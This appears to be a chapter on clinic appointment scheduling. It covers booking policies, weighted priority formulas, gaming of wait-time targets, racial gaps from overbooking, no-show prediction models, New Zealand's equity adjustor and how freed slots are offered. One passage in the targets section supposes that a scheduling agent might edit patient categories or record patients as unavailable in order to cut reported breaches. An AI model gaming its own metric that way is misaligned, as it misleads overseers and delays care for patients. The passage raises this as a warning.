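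In their model, the state *s* is the number of patients already booked on each future day plus the number in each category still waiting for a date. The action *a* says how many patients to book on each day and how many to send to overtime. Costs come from late bookings, overtime and putting off the decision. The lowest expected cost from any state onwards, *v*(*s*), satisfies

*v*(*s*) = minₐ { *c*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s*′) }

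Here *c* is today's cost, *P* is the probability that tomorrow's state will be *s*′, and *γ* makes later costs count slightly less. The last term accounts for future patients, because using an early slot today raises the cost of tomorrow's state.

There are far too many states for an exact solution. Some versions with just two categories and three days took two days to solve. Patrick and colleagues therefore approximated *v* with a weighted sum of the bookings and the patients waiting, which gave a policy simple enough for a clerk to follow:

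1. Fill any space left tomorrow, taking patients in order of urgency.
2. Give the most urgent patients the earliest slots.
3. Book everyone else on the last free day within their target, working backwards if that day is full.
4. Use overtime for patients who would otherwise miss their targets.

A simulation compared the new policy with the best fixed booking limit in a small clinic with 10 slots a day. An average of 10 new patients arrived each day, five in the most urgent class with a target wait of 7 days, three with a target of 14 days and two with a target of 21. Overtime cost 100 per patient, and the penalty for each day of lateness was 20, 10 or 5, from the most urgent class to the least. The fixed limit booked a patient in the middle urgency class on a given day only if at least seven slots were free, and a patient in the least urgent class only if at least nine were. Under this limit,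 9.7% of patients were booked later than their target, including 48% of the least urgent, and 4.2% needed overtime. Under the new policy, 0.1% were booked late and 0.8% needed overtime, and the clinic used 99% of its slots instead of 96%.

Much of the benefit came from overtime. In a similar simulation in *Reducing Wait Times through Operations Research*, Patrick (2008) tried using overtime only when the next 30 days were full, and 53% of the most urgent patients got late appointments. Patrick argues that booking a patient late only delays the need for overtime. A clinic that can't pay for occasional overtime shouldn't expect the same benefit, and if demand far exceeded capacity, a clinic's overtime costs would rise sharply.

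The policy keeps early slots free by making less urgent patients wait. Patrick and colleagues acknowledge that these patients nearly always wait exactly as long as their target allows. The exceptions are those referred just before a day with empty slots. A patient might fairly object to waiting 21 days when the clinic had room on day 10, even if it was holding that slot in case someone sicker needed it.

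Li, Cire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dual-Based Weight Selection for Approximate Linear Programming* that designers must decide in which states the approximation should be most accurate, and that they often rely on rules of thumb or undocumented assumptions. Their method repeatedly adjusts the weight given to each state until the weights match how often the resulting policy reaches those states. In their tests on queueing and scheduling problems, this could improve decisions substantially if the approximation was detailed enough to make use of the adjusted weights.

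### Hard limits and weighted sums

A clinic can set a target wait in its software as a hard limit that every schedule must respect, or as one term in a weighted sum. *Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty* (2026) uses hard limits. Managers set the longest acceptable wait, such as six months, and the method calculates how many patients the hospital must admit at a time to meet it. The paper gives Brazil's public health system as an example of where this matters, because the system is legally required to treat everyone who needs care.

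A hard limit promises patients a maximum wait, but a clinic can keep that promise only if it has enough capacity. B and D are both already past their targets, and there is one slot on Thursday. If the software treats those targets as absolute, it will find no valid schedule and return no answer. The clinic needs a second rule for this situation, and an overloaded clinic will use that rule for most of its decisions.

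A weighted sum always gives an answer, because a good score on one factor can offset a bad score on another. *A Two-Stage Operating Room Allocation Framework for Reducing Surgical Waiting Lists* (2026) gives more operating time to specialties whose patients have waited longer on average. The researchers would have included clinical urgency too, but they had no past urgency scores, so their experiments ranked patients by waiting time alone. In such cases, the rule is determined by missing data rather than by anyone's view of fairness.

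The weights can also have effects that are hard to see. The AI system in Gupta and colleagues' simulation computes

Priority = 0.45*U* + 0.20*A* + 0.20*W* + 0.15*L*

where *U* is urgency, *A* is a finer score for how ill the patient is, *W* is waiting and *L* favours less busy doctors. They cap *W* at 0.3, so waiting can add at most 0.06. A "critical" patient scores 1.0 for urgency and a "high" patient 0.75, a difference worth 0.11 in the total. If the other factors are equal, a "high" patient can therefore never overtake a "critical" one, however long the wait. The formula looks like a compromise between urgency and waiting, but between those two categories it works as strict priority.

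Many priority scores in use are weighted sums, including the one Auckland used for surgery, and some clinics may let a language model supply the weights. Whoever sets the weights should test the formula on pairs of patients to check that it ranks them as intended. A reasonable compromise is to set hard limits on waiting time only for the few conditions where delay is dangerous, keep enough capacity to meet those limits, and use weights for everyone else.

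### How wait targets distort the order

Once managers count how many patients miss a wait-time target, the target can affect who is seen next. The direct evidence comes mainly from emergency departments. According to Oz and colleagues, research such as Ding and colleagues' (2019) work on Canadian triage shows that a patient's chance of being seen rises faster as the wait approaches the target. This may be harmless if the target reflects a real medical risk, but it's harmful if doctors pass over a sicker patient whose deadline is further away.

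A cluster of waits just under the target can result from gaming, but Patrick and colleagues' policy produces the same pattern by design, because it books less urgent patients as late as their targets allow. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to look at who was passed over while those patients were being seen.

The way a clinic counts breaches also matters. If it reports the share of patients seen within their target, giving Thursday's slot to A or C counts as a success, but giving it to B or D counts as a failure because they have already missed their targets. The clinic therefore gains nothing on this measure by seeing B or D soon. If it instead reports the share of people still waiting who are within their target, as England's 18-week standard does, seeing either B or D improves the figure by the same amount, although D is 80 days overdue and B only 16. Seeing C doesn't improve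 the figure on Thursday, but it prevents a new breach the following week.

The easiest way to meet a target may be to change the records. If a clinician moved C from P2 to P3, C's target would double to 84 days and the ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.42, though C would be no healthier and no closer to an appointment. A scheduling agent told to minimise breaches could produce similar results without anyone intending them, especially if it can edit categories or record a patient as unavailable. The agent should therefore not have permission to change the data used to score it.

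Patrick found that lengthening the official wait-time target for the least urgent class may bring temporary relief but has no lasting benefit, because the most urgent class largely determines how much overtime a clinic needs. Giving the most urgent class a little flexibility in timing helped more. In a simulated hospital that normally scanned inpatients on the day of the request, letting 10% of them wait one more day cut overtime from 4.27 scans a day to 2.67.

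Patrick recommends reporting the share of patients in each urgency class who are seen within a clinically desirable time, because averages hide the longest waits. This is better than a single average, but it still treats someone one day late the same as someone a year late. A clinic should also publish how far patients are past their targets and how many changed category while waiting. Those figures would show D's extra 80 days and any sudden rise in the number of P2 patients moved to P3 just before their deadlines.

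## Unequal waits between groups and two ways of correcting them

A ranking rule that ignores ethnicity and income can still leave some groups of patients waiting longer than others. When American clinics overbook, Black patients can spend longer in the waiting room because software predicts that they will miss appointments. In New Zealand, Māori and Pacific patients tended to wait longer for planned care, and some hospitals responded by letting ethnicity help determine the order of the waiting list. The delays are minutes in the American clinics and months in New Zealand. In both cases, the most direct correction uses the patient's ethnicity, and people disagree about whether a clinic should do that.

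### How overbooking makes some patients wait

Overbooking means giving one appointment time to more than one patient in the expectation that some will not come. A clinic can choose whom to overbook with a model that estimates each patient's chance of being a no-show. Scheduling software then looks for the schedule with the lowest cost, usually a weighted sum such as

Cost = *αW* + *βI* + *γO*

where *W* is the time patients spend in the waiting room, *I* is the time the clinician sits idle and *O* is overtime. The clinic chooses the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*.

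Suppose patients A to D share three half-hour slots, and the clinic double-books the last one. Their chances of attending, all invented, are 95% for A, 90% for B, 70% for C and 80% for D. If the two patients in the last slot, *i* and *j*, both come, one of them waits half an hour and the clinician finishes half an hour late. The chance of this is *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. The expected number of idle slots is 3 − Σ*p* + *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, because each patient who attends fills a slot unless another patient is already in it.

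Waiting, idle time and overtime therefore all rise with *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ. The schedule with the lowest weighted sum of the three pairs the two patients least likely to attend, C and D, whatever positive weights the clinic has chosen. If C comes, D has an 80% chance of coming too, so if a coin toss decides who goes first, C has a 40% chance of waiting half an hour, while A never waits.

Delays can also spread to the next patient. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which five patients share four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00. The software double-books two Black patients and puts a third in the slot right after them. If the first two both attend, one waits 30 minutes and the third may also start late. Of the two non-Black patients, one never waits and the other waits only if all three Black patients attend.

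The predictions behind such a schedule can be accurate on average. Black patients in the United States have missed more appointments than others, which Shanklin and colleagues connect to low income. Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc* (2023) mentions difficulty getting time off work and paying for transport or childcare. Only patients who come sit in the waiting room, so giving the worst slots to those who often miss appointments penalizes people who have done what the clinic asked, though some might still think it fair.

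### The size of the gap and the cost of closing it

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, measured the effect with data from a large American specialty clinic where about 60% of patients were white and 30% Black. The data covered about 40,000 appointments (Jercich, *Study*). With standard scheduling methods, Black patients waited about 30% longer than other patients.

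To close the gap, the researchers changed what the software minimises. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the expected waits of Black and non-Black patients, the new objective is roughly

*α* max(*W*₁, *W*₂) + *βI* + *γO*

so the software can reduce the waiting term only by helping whichever group would wait longer. The researchers call this the race-aware objective. They also tried a race-unaware version, which protects the individual patients who would wait longest and never looks at race. Shanklin and colleagues compare both with two simpler remedies that change the predictions instead.

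| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard predictions and objective | About 30% | None (the baseline) |
| No individual predictions | None | 14% |
| Predictions without socio-economic data | 10% | 4% |
| Race-unaware objective | 8% | 4% |
| Race-aware objective | No significant difference | 1% |

The race-aware objective probably reduces efficiency so little because many schedules are almost equally efficient. The standard method picks the most efficient one, however small its advantage, without considering who waits. The race-aware objective still uses predictions of who is likely to miss an appointment, so it can keep most of the benefit of overbooking while spreading the bad slots more evenly.

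Equal group averages don't protect everyone. A white patient with an unreliable bus service and a long record of missed visits can still get an overbooked slot every time. Shanklin and colleagues describe a different kind of rule that would help such a patient by reserving, say, 20% of the good slots for the third of patients with the highest predicted no-show risk. They also describe a version based on race. If 30% of patients are Black, the software might consider only schedules that give Black patients at least 20% of the good slots and non-Black patients at least 60%. The risk-based rule is more useful for C, who needs an interpreter, because it applies whatever C's ethnicity.

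All these figures come from one clinic's data, so the 30% gap and the 1% loss won't be exactly the same at another. The gap depends on how much no-show rates differ between groups and on how much the clinic overbooks. But any group with lower predicted attendance will get more of the bad slots, whether the group is defined by race, language or poverty.

### Why deleting race from the inputs is not enough

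Removing race from the data does little if other recorded features act as proxies for it. Postcode, marital status and employment all correlate with race in the United States. Samorani and colleagues removed socio-economic features like these, but a 10% gap remained because a patient's history of missed visits also correlates with race.

A patient's history of missed visits is one of the most useful predictors of future no-shows, so a developer can't remove it without making the predictions much worse. C's two missed visits may reflect a language barrier, and a model with no field for language could still learn to put patients who need interpreters in overbooked slots.

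Suppliers have nevertheless removed such variables from their models. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) reports that one no-show model built into an American record system originally used ethnicity, religion, body mass index and "financial class". An English hospital trust that bought a model from a US supplier received a version without sex or ethnicity, which the supplier had removed after concerns about bias. Removing ethnicity prevents a model from treating two otherwise identical patients differently because of it. But real patients also differ in other ways, so the clinic still has to measure how long each group waits.

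Laws against discrimination may also make developers reluctant to use race, even to reduce a disparity. In 2022, Shanklin and colleagues wrote that American law regulated the explicit use of race in housing, lending and hiring but not in health care, and they thought a race-aware appointment schedule was unlikely to be prohibited. They also said that courts had not settled how the law on indirect discrimination applies to AI, and that the answer varies between countries. A clinic would need current legal advice before adopting their method.

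### How well deployed models predict no-shows

More than 142 health care organisations use Epic's no-show model. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's first version on 92,457 adults at 12 community clinics in north Texas, where patients missed 23% of appointments. Its AUC was 0.58, meaning it had a 58% chance of giving a higher risk score to a random patient who missed a visit than to a random patient who didn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

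The model also overestimated no-show risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk ones. It predicted about 14% fewer no-shows than occurred among Black patients, and 27% more than occurred in a group that combined patients from the smaller racial groups with those whose race wasn't recorded.

Whether such an error hurts a group depends on how the clinic uses the score, so a developer can't judge whether a no-show model is fair without knowing that use. If staff phone high-risk patients to offer help, Black patients will miss out on some calls because the model underestimates their risk. If the clinic gives high-risk patients overbooked slots, the same error spares some Black patients those slots, and correcting it would probably widen the gap in waiting times.

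At Mount Sinai in New York, the Epic model did somewhat better. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded 2.9 million of its predictions for 791,319 patients between May and December 2025 and found an AUC of 0.646. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their visit, but 58.5% did. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so an average over the whole hospital would hide an error like this. Women's health accounted for 42% of evening appointments, compared with 6% at other times.

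More troubling for a scheduling agent, the model overestimated how much the no-show risk rose for appointments that had been changed after booking. It predicted a risk 10.2 percentage points higher for these appointments, but the real no-show rate was only 3.8 points higher. An agent that moves C's appointment to make room for someone else could therefore make C look much less reliable than C is. If the agent also uses the predicted risk to decide whom to overbook, C is more likely to get a double-booked slot at the new time.

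Researchers are developing software that overbooks more aggressively. Amalina and An (2026), in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program by trial and error to decide whether to book each patient alone, double-book them or turn them away. In a simulated clinic where about 40% of patients missed their appointments, the best version reached an effective slot utilisation of 0.79, against 0.64 when every patient was booked alone. A simple rule that double-booked patients above a fixed no-show risk reached at most 0.71.

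The program's goals were to use slots well, avoid having both patients in a double-booked slot turn up, and keep expected attendance close to one patient per slot. A high predicted no-show risk influenced its decision to double-book most strongly. The simulation ends when patients arrive, so it measures how often two patients turn up together but not how long either one waits. Before using such a program, a clinic would have to add waiting time to the simulation and compare it across groups.

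### Using predictions to offer help

Staff can use the same prediction to decide whom to phone. Flagel cites a review of three randomised trials of targeted calls, in which the median reduction in the risk of a no-show was 39%. In a trial of patient navigators (staff who help people get to their appointments), the reduction was 45%. The review also covered three studies of overbooking, but the evidence that it had any effect was of very low certainty.

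A trial at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system that treats many low-income patients, tested phone calls to patients whose predicted no-show risk was at least 15%. The no-show rate was 33% with the calls and 36% without them. Among Black patients it was 36% with the calls and 42% without, so the calls narrowed the gap between Black patients and patients overall. One of the researchers, quoted by Case Western Reserve University, said that minority patients were more likely to answer the phone. Another American health system tried a no-show model for outreach but rejected overbooking because of its effect on equity.

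Phone calls don't always reduce no-shows. In *From prediction to practice*, a study of MRI appointments in 2023, staff tried to phone 274 high-risk patients, and 21.9% of them missed their scan, compared with 22.0% of 460 patients in the control group. Only 58% of the patients they called answered. Of those who answered, 18.4% missed their scan, compared with 26.7% of those who didn't, but people who pick up the phone may be more likely to attend anyway.

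*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* (Laverty, McCawley and colleagues, 2025) covers nine outpatient services at an English hospital trust where staff used predictions of non-attendance to decide whom to call. The call script included an offer of transport or an interpreter. Three services significantly reduced their no-show rates, but all three were running other schemes to improve attendance, and one of them had called only 3% of its eligible patients. At another of the three, the rate fell from 10.0% to 7.2% when staff called 39% of patients, but was 10.3% in a second phase, when they called 8%.

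Many staff didn't know whom to call or how often, and some didn't see the calls as part of their job. A scheduling agent could make far more calls than they did, but it would still have to arrange any transport or interpreter it offered and speak a language the patient understands.

It's also unclear how much predicting no-shows adds. Flagel found no study that directly compared targeted reminders with reminders sent to everyone. In an Israeli trial covering 14 hospitals, the best of several text messages cut no-shows from 21.1% to 14.2% without any prediction. A clinic could reasonably start by sending everyone a better reminder in their own language, then use predictions to decide who gets help that is too expensive to give everyone, such as a navigator's time.

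### New Zealand's equity adjustor

Helping patients attend is useful once they have an appointment, but it doesn't change who is offered one first. Hospital staff in Auckland tried to correct unequal waits by changing the order of the waiting list.

Two attempts to correct unequal waits in 2020 were crude, according to Health New Zealand's *Evaluation of two tools used for waitlist prioritisation for planned care* (2024). One, which was never fully implemented, moved Māori and Pacific patients from P4 to P3. The other credited them with 30 extra days of waiting in the adult cardiovascular service. On the Thursday list, if D were Māori, the first rule would move D to P3, ahead of B, because D has waited 200 days and B has waited 100. If A were Māori and C were not, the second rule would count A's 20-day wait as 50 days and move A ahead of C, who has waited 35.

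The equity adjustor was meant to be more precise. An analyst and a surgeon built the first version for Auckland's urology service, and from 31 October 2022 the hospital applied it to everyone on its waiting lists for planned procedures. Auckland later extended it to first specialist appointments, and two specialties in Northland adopted it. The Southern district built its own tool, which used clinical urgency, deprivation, ethnicity, and either rural residence or earlier emergency department visits.

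Khokhar (2022), in *Equity Adjustor*, sets out the formula for the Auckland version. Written compactly, it is

Score = *s* + *r*₁ min(*w*, *m*) + *r*₂ max(*w* − *m*, 0) + [(*d* − 1)/50]*w* + *R*

Here *w* is the number of days waited and *s* is the starting score. Patients gain *r*₁ points a day for the first *m* days and *r*₂ points a day after that. The deprivation level of the patient's neighbourhood, *d*, runs from 1 to 10, with 10 the most deprived. *R* is 20 for patients who live outside the three Auckland districts and 0 for everyone else. The tool is a form of accumulating priority in which some patients start with more points and the daily rate changes after *m* days.

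Ethnicity has no term of its own. The values of *s*, *r*₁, *r*₂ and *m* come from a table with a separate row for each combination of clinical priority and ethnic group, and each service can set its own values. The groups are Māori, Pacific and other. Khokhar's example is a Māori P2 patient from a remote area with a deprivation level of 9, who has waited 436 days:

160 + 1.6 × 35 + 7 × 401 + (8/50) × 436 + 20 = 3112.8

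| Part of the score | Points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 160 | 5% |
| First 35 days | 56 | 2% |
| Next 401 days | 2,807 | 90% |
| Deprivation | 70 | 2% |
| Remote location | 20 | Under 1% |

Deprivation and remoteness barely matter for this patient, who has waited more than a year. At the later rate of 7 points a day, living in a very deprived area is worth ten days of waiting, and living far from the hospital is worth about three. The breakdown doesn't show ethnicity's contribution separately, because it is already included in the starting score and the daily rates. To find it, a manager would have to rescore the patient using the row for another ethnic group.

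The formula can also let a less urgent patient pass a more urgent one. In Khokhar's settings, a Māori P1 patient starts with 250 points and gains 2.2 a day for nine days, then 9 a day. By day 14, the usual limit for P1, this patient has 314.8 points before any addition for deprivation or remoteness. A Māori P2 patient exceeds that score on day 50, eight days after the usual P2 limit. This matters only if the hospital hasn't booked the P1 patient by day 14, which might happen in a service with a serious backlog.

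### How scores became bookings

A score only matters if staff use it to decide whom to call. Under the guidelines, each service should calculate a booking threshold from its capacity. In Khokhar's example, 600 patients are waiting and the service can treat 25 a week. It books four weeks ahead, so 100 patients should have a date at any time. If the patient in 100th place has 1,250 points, staff should book everyone with at least 1,250.

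Changing the scores also changes the threshold. If a manager gives Pacific P3 patients more points, some of them rise above 1,250, the 100th-highest score rises, and other patients fall below the new threshold. Khokhar warns that in several services, no set of scores is likely to meet every target. Under the guidelines, managers should therefore check whether long-waiting patients are overtaking more urgent ones and whether the extra points for Māori and Pacific patients are doing too much harm to patients in the category above. The clinical directors responsible for each service had to approve the result.

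Staff could override the order, and services didn't have to use the tool. The score affected only when staff contacted a patient, and other factors could still delay the operation. The formula alone therefore doesn't show how much sooner anyone had surgery. A scheduling agent that automatically booked everyone above the threshold would apply the formula much more strictly than Auckland's booking staff had to.

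### What the 2024 review could establish

Health New Zealand, the national public health service, commissioned the review in June 2023. An independently chaired panel examined both tools and could not determine whether they had reduced inequities. Hospitals had introduced them alongside several other measures to reduce waits after the COVID-19 pandemic. Some waits improved, but in several cases the improvement had begun before the tool was introduced. Nobody had planned an evaluation or set up regular audits, and the developers hadn't documented how they built or changed the tools. Most staff the panel interviewed thought the tools had helped as part of the wider package.

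The panel found no evidence of harm, but hospitals don't routinely track harm to people on waiting lists beyond measuring how long they wait. The panel also said it couldn't assess the tools' effect on individuals or groups. If a patient of another ethnicity had waited two months longer and got worse as a result, the available data might not have shown it.

Overtaking was also hard to assess. The developers intended that no patient would outscore someone in a more urgent category who had waited equally long. This sometimes happened anyway, and staff reportedly found and corrected those cases by hand.

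The panel's main technical criticism was that the developers had not derived the weights from data. They had relied on their understanding of known inequities and on the opinions of local analysts and clinicians, without seeking expert statistical support. As a result, the points for ethnicity or deprivation might not match the delays faced by patients in those groups, and the panel warned that the tools could be ineffective or introduce new risks.

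### The argument over using ethnicity

Some surgeons objected that medical condition, not ethnicity, should decide how soon a patient is treated. This is a serious objection because the extra points go to individuals, while the disadvantage is an average across the group. A wealthy Māori patient who saw a specialist quickly gets the same starting score as one who spent months trying to see a family doctor. A poor patient of another ethnicity may have had the same trouble but get only the small additions for deprivation and remoteness. Someone who loses a place to another patient in the same urgency category may be just as ill as that patient.

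The panel replied that the existing system was not neutral. Māori in New Zealand live about seven years less than the population as a whole, and Pacific people about five years less. Māori have poorer access to family doctors and are more likely to wait a long time for a first specialist appointment. Socio-economic differences don't fully explain the gap in health. A patient's place on the surgical list therefore reflects earlier delays, and ranking patients by the date they joined it carries those delays forward.

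The clinical priority scores are also open to bias. In a 2006 study of heart bypass patients that the panel cites, Māori and Pacific patients received slightly higher scores, but the researchers doubted that this reflected their greater need. The higher scores didn't lead to higher final priority. Surgeons also varied in how they used the scores. In a 2004 survey, a fifth of surgeons thought the scoring systems were effective, and nearly three-quarters preferred their own judgement. Studies have found that some surgeons decide whether to operate before they fill in the score.

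New Zealand law also supports some adjustment. A 2022 act requires the health service to pursue equal health outcomes, particularly for Māori. The Bill of Rights Act allows measures taken in good faith to help people disadvantaged by discrimination, but they must be rational and proportionate to the disadvantage. The panel concluded that an adjustment tool was legally and ethically justifiable, and that Health New Zealand had a duty to work towards equitable outcomes.

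That conclusion supports making an adjustment more than it supports the specific numbers in Auckland's table. Extra points are hard to justify as proportionate if nobody has measured the delay they are meant to correct. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that Māori P2 patients wait 12 days longer than other P2 patients with similar conditions. A credit of about 12 days would be easy to explain, and the hospital could shrink it as the gap closed. The hospital would also have to check that the credit wasn't pushing patients in other groups past a safe wait.

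Many critics would prefer to measure each patient's disadvantage directly. A hospital could count from the first request for help and add time for letters sent in the wrong language or appointments the hospital cancelled. This would help C regardless of ethnicity and avoid giving extra points to people who had no such delays. This method should be the first choice where the records are good enough. But the people with the worst access often have the least complete records, and a visit to the doctor that never happened leaves no date to count from. The overbooking research is another reason for caution, because two of the three methods that avoided race left part of the gap, and the one that closed it made the schedule 14% less efficient.

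New Zealand's deprivation index describes the average for a small area, so it can misjudge individuals, just as ethnicity can. Giving the index more weight would help poor patients of every ethnicity, which seems fairer than the tiny addition in Khokhar's example. But it would not correct for disadvantages that Māori patients face compared with other patients on the same income.

A clinic has the strongest case for correcting a gap in waiting times when its own software creates the gap. Samorani and colleagues could measure the extra waiting that the schedule caused and show that a different objective removed it with little downside. The Auckland hospital was trying to make up for delays that had arisen across a whole health system, with one adjustment near the end of the process. It had strong reasons to act but much less evidence about how large the correction should be, and a mistake could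 make another patient wait weeks or months longer.

Health New Zealand withdrew the tools in 2024. That September, the government told its agencies to provide services according to need and to make a strong case before targeting an ethnic group. Hospitals can still act on language, distance or repeated cancellations when these delay a patient's care. The older priority scores also remain in place, though the panel had no mandate to evaluate them as closely as the equity tools.

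## Offering a freed slot: preference, speed of reply and patients' own agents

A clinic can rank its patients carefully and still give a freed slot to whoever answers fastest. After the ranking, the clinic has to reach a patient, who must read the message, work out whether they can come, and reply in time.

### Batches, single offers and ranked batches

Suppose the clinic ranks patients by urgency and then by time waited, so the order is C, A, B, D. A slot for 9:00 on Thursday becomes free at 9:00 on Tuesday. B and C each have a 50% chance of accepting it, and A has a 60% chance. All three may take up to 12 hours to accept, and they don't reply if they don't want the slot. D's software always accepts within seconds. These figures are invented.

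The clinic could send a batch offer to all four patients, or offer the slot to one patient at a time and hold it for 12 hours each time. It could also write to all four, collect replies for 12 hours, and give the slot to the highest-ranked patient who said yes, which might be called a ranked batch.

| Method | A gets it | B gets it | C gets it | D gets it | Slot stays empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
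| Batch offer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One at a time, until the visit | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| One at a time, stopping a day before | 30% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Ranked batch | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0% |

The batch offer fills the slot at once, but always with D. Single offers follow the ranking but take up to a day and a half. If the clinic stops making offers a day before the visit to give patients some notice, it reaches only C and A, and the slot stays empty one time in five. The ranked batch gives each patient the same chance as a full round of single offers and takes 12 hours.

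With a ranked batch, an average of 2.6 of the four patients accept, so 1.6 are disappointed to learn that someone else got the slot. An ordinary batch offer disappoints just as many, because A, B and C still try to accept and find the slot gone. The clinic can reduce the disappointment by asking patients whether they would take the slot, without promising it to them.

Offering a slot to one person at a time is slowest when few people accept. *Childcare Waitlists* (Zhong, Li and Veeraraghavan, 2026) models a childcare centre that contacts families in turn. If each family accepts with probability *p* and takes an average time of 1/*γ* to answer, filling a place takes on average 1/*p* offers and 1/(*pγ*) of time. With a 25% chance of acceptance and 12 hours per offer, that is two days, which is all the time the clinic has before Thursday.

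Many of the wasted offers in this model go to families who have found care elsewhere but stayed on the list. Zhong and colleagues estimate that checking the list at the best frequency would cut a centre's monthly costs by about 13% and raise the share of places in use by about 3.5 percentage points. A clinic could also check its list before slots open. But a patient who can't read the message looks the same to the clinic as one who no longer needs an appointment, so staff should phone C before removing C from the list.

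Transplant services have even less time. *A Simulation-Optimization Framework To Improve The Organ Transplantation Offering System* (Erazo, Goldsman and colleagues, 2022) describes the American system, in which the first transplant centre to get an offer has an hour to answer and later ones have 30 minutes. In the paper's simulation, making one offer at a time placed 80.8% of usable kidneys and took about ten hours per kidney. Varying the number of simultaneous offers by the kidney's quality and location placed 84.7% and took 37% less time.

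Simultaneous offers helped much less with livers. Making 15 offers at once raised the share placed only from 91.0% to 91.9%, and more than 2,600 extra patients a year accepted a liver that went to someone else. This is probably because teams refuse kidneys more often. With single offers, it took about 113 offers to place a kidney and about 24 to place a liver. The best batch size also depended on the researchers' choice to score a transplant at 1,000 points and a disappointed patient at minus 300.

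A clinic could also change its method as time runs out. *The ETKidney simulator* (2025) models kidney allocation by the European organ exchange Eurotransplant. It makes a limited number of offers in ranked order and then, if a kidney is left, puts patients near the donor first. A clinic could follow its ranking until Wednesday afternoon and then give the slot to the first patient who replies, because it may otherwise go unused. The clinic should track how many slots reach the second stage, since a slow first stage would mean that most slots go to whoever replies fastest.

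### Who gets the slots from automated waitlists

American hospitals commonly use automated waitlists that message a batch of patients when an earlier appointment opens. A patient who does nothing keeps their existing appointment. Woodcock, Profeta and Siegel (2026), in *Automated Waitlists for Ambulatory Appointment Scheduling*, collected data from 90 US health systems that use such a tool. The median system offered a slot to 10 patients at once, sent three batches a day, and filled 25% of the slots it offered. Staff could still fill the other 75% by hand.

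The researchers then looked more closely at ten systems with some of the highest fill rates (median 38.8%). Patients there who accepted an offer were typically seen in 8 days instead of 44, or 36 days sooner. They missed 3.1% of these appointments, compared with 6.6% for all appointments, though people are probably less likely to forget a date next week that they have just chosen. Woodcock and colleagues didn't follow what happened to the later appointments these patients gave up, so the 36-day gain doesn't show that the average wait fell.

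Five of the ten systems favoured some cohorts of patients. The survey question gave clinical acuity, new or established status, employees and recent cancellations as examples, so a "yes" could mean that either sicker patients or hospital staff heard first. Woodcock and colleagues write that the automated waitlist isn't currently designed to account for acuity. Among the ways they list of adapting the tool, their example of a priority population is health system employees, whom Persad and colleagues would favour only in narrow cases.

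Some settings affect who gets a slot without looking like priority rules. All ten systems let staff book a slot while patients were still considering it, so a caller could take Thursday's appointment before C had replied. Eight excluded patients with linked appointments, such as a scan followed by a visit, which probably leaves out many people with complicated illnesses. One manager said patients who needed Creole got no offers because the messages came only in English and Spanish. Another said that with text messages, "whoever sees it first gets the spot".

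Two Californian health systems have published more detail about Fast Pass, the waitlist tool in Epic's record system. Patients join the waitlist through the online portal, so C, who has no account, would never hear about the Thursday slot.

At the University of California San Francisco, patients had 12 hours to reply to an offer. Ganeshan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Electronic Health Record–Based Automated Self-Rescheduling Tool to Improve Patient Access*, counted 60,660 offers for 21,978 slots over about nine months. Patients filled 30.5% of the slots, and those who completed their visits came a median of 14 days sooner.

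About 95% of the offers went to patients whose main language was English. They accepted 11.3% of their offers, while Chinese speakers accepted 6.4%. After adjusting for age, visit type and other factors, the researchers found that the odds of accepting were 38% lower for Chinese speakers than for English speakers, and 14% lower for people aged 65 or over than for those under 40. Among patients who accepted, the researchers found no difference in visit completion by language, which suggests the offer was the main obstacle.

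Sutter Health offered each slot to five patients at a time. In *Patient-Centric Scheduling With the Implementation of Health Information Technology*, Chung, Martinez and colleagues (2020) analysed 177,311 offers from the second half of 2018. Patients accepted 8.3% of them, enough to fill about a third of the slots. They opened 53% only after the offer had expired or someone else had taken the slot, and never opened another 19%.

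Early-morning offers expired after 30 minutes, and patients accepted 3.5% of them. Evening offers stayed open for at least nine hours unless someone took the slot, and patients accepted 13.1%. The evening offers were also for later dates, but a large difference remained after Chung and colleagues adjusted for that.

Patients aged 18 to 49 accepted 9.7% of their offers, compared with 6.4% for those aged 65 or over. People with the most other illnesses accepted 6.7%, compared with 8.5% for people with none. That gap largely disappeared after adjustment for age, text messaging and other factors, but in practice sicker patients were still less likely to accept an earlier visit. The offers did sort patients by need to some extent, since people with only acute conditions accepted more often than people due for a preventive visit. A clinic could sort by need more reliably with the urgency categories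 it already has.

### Using preferences without penalising refusals

A clinic can waste fewer offers by asking patients in advance what they could accept, as Chung and colleagues suggest. Patients could say which times suit them, how far they can travel, whether they want a particular clinician, and how much notice they need. The agent should use the answers only to decide which slots to offer each patient, because giving points for flexibility would move A ahead of people with fixed shifts or no car.

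Even a simple filter can hurt patients who can take few slots. Suppose 20 slots open in a month, A can take any of them, and C can take only the four on days when an interpreter works. If A and C have equal claims and the clinic ignores this difference, A will probably be seen sooner. The clinic can give C first refusal on the interpreter days, because A has 16 other chances. It should also check whether it can remove the limit, because C may have no preference for those four days and a telephone interpreter could make the other 16 usable.

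The order in which an agent shows slots to a patient matters too. *Managing Appointment Booking under Customer Choices* (2016) finds that offering one type of slot at a time, rather than several types at once, raises the fill rate by 6–8% on average. It lets the clinic hold back the slots that later patients are most likely to need. But a patient who accepts the first suggestion may miss a time that would have suited them better, so the agent should at least mention that other times are available.

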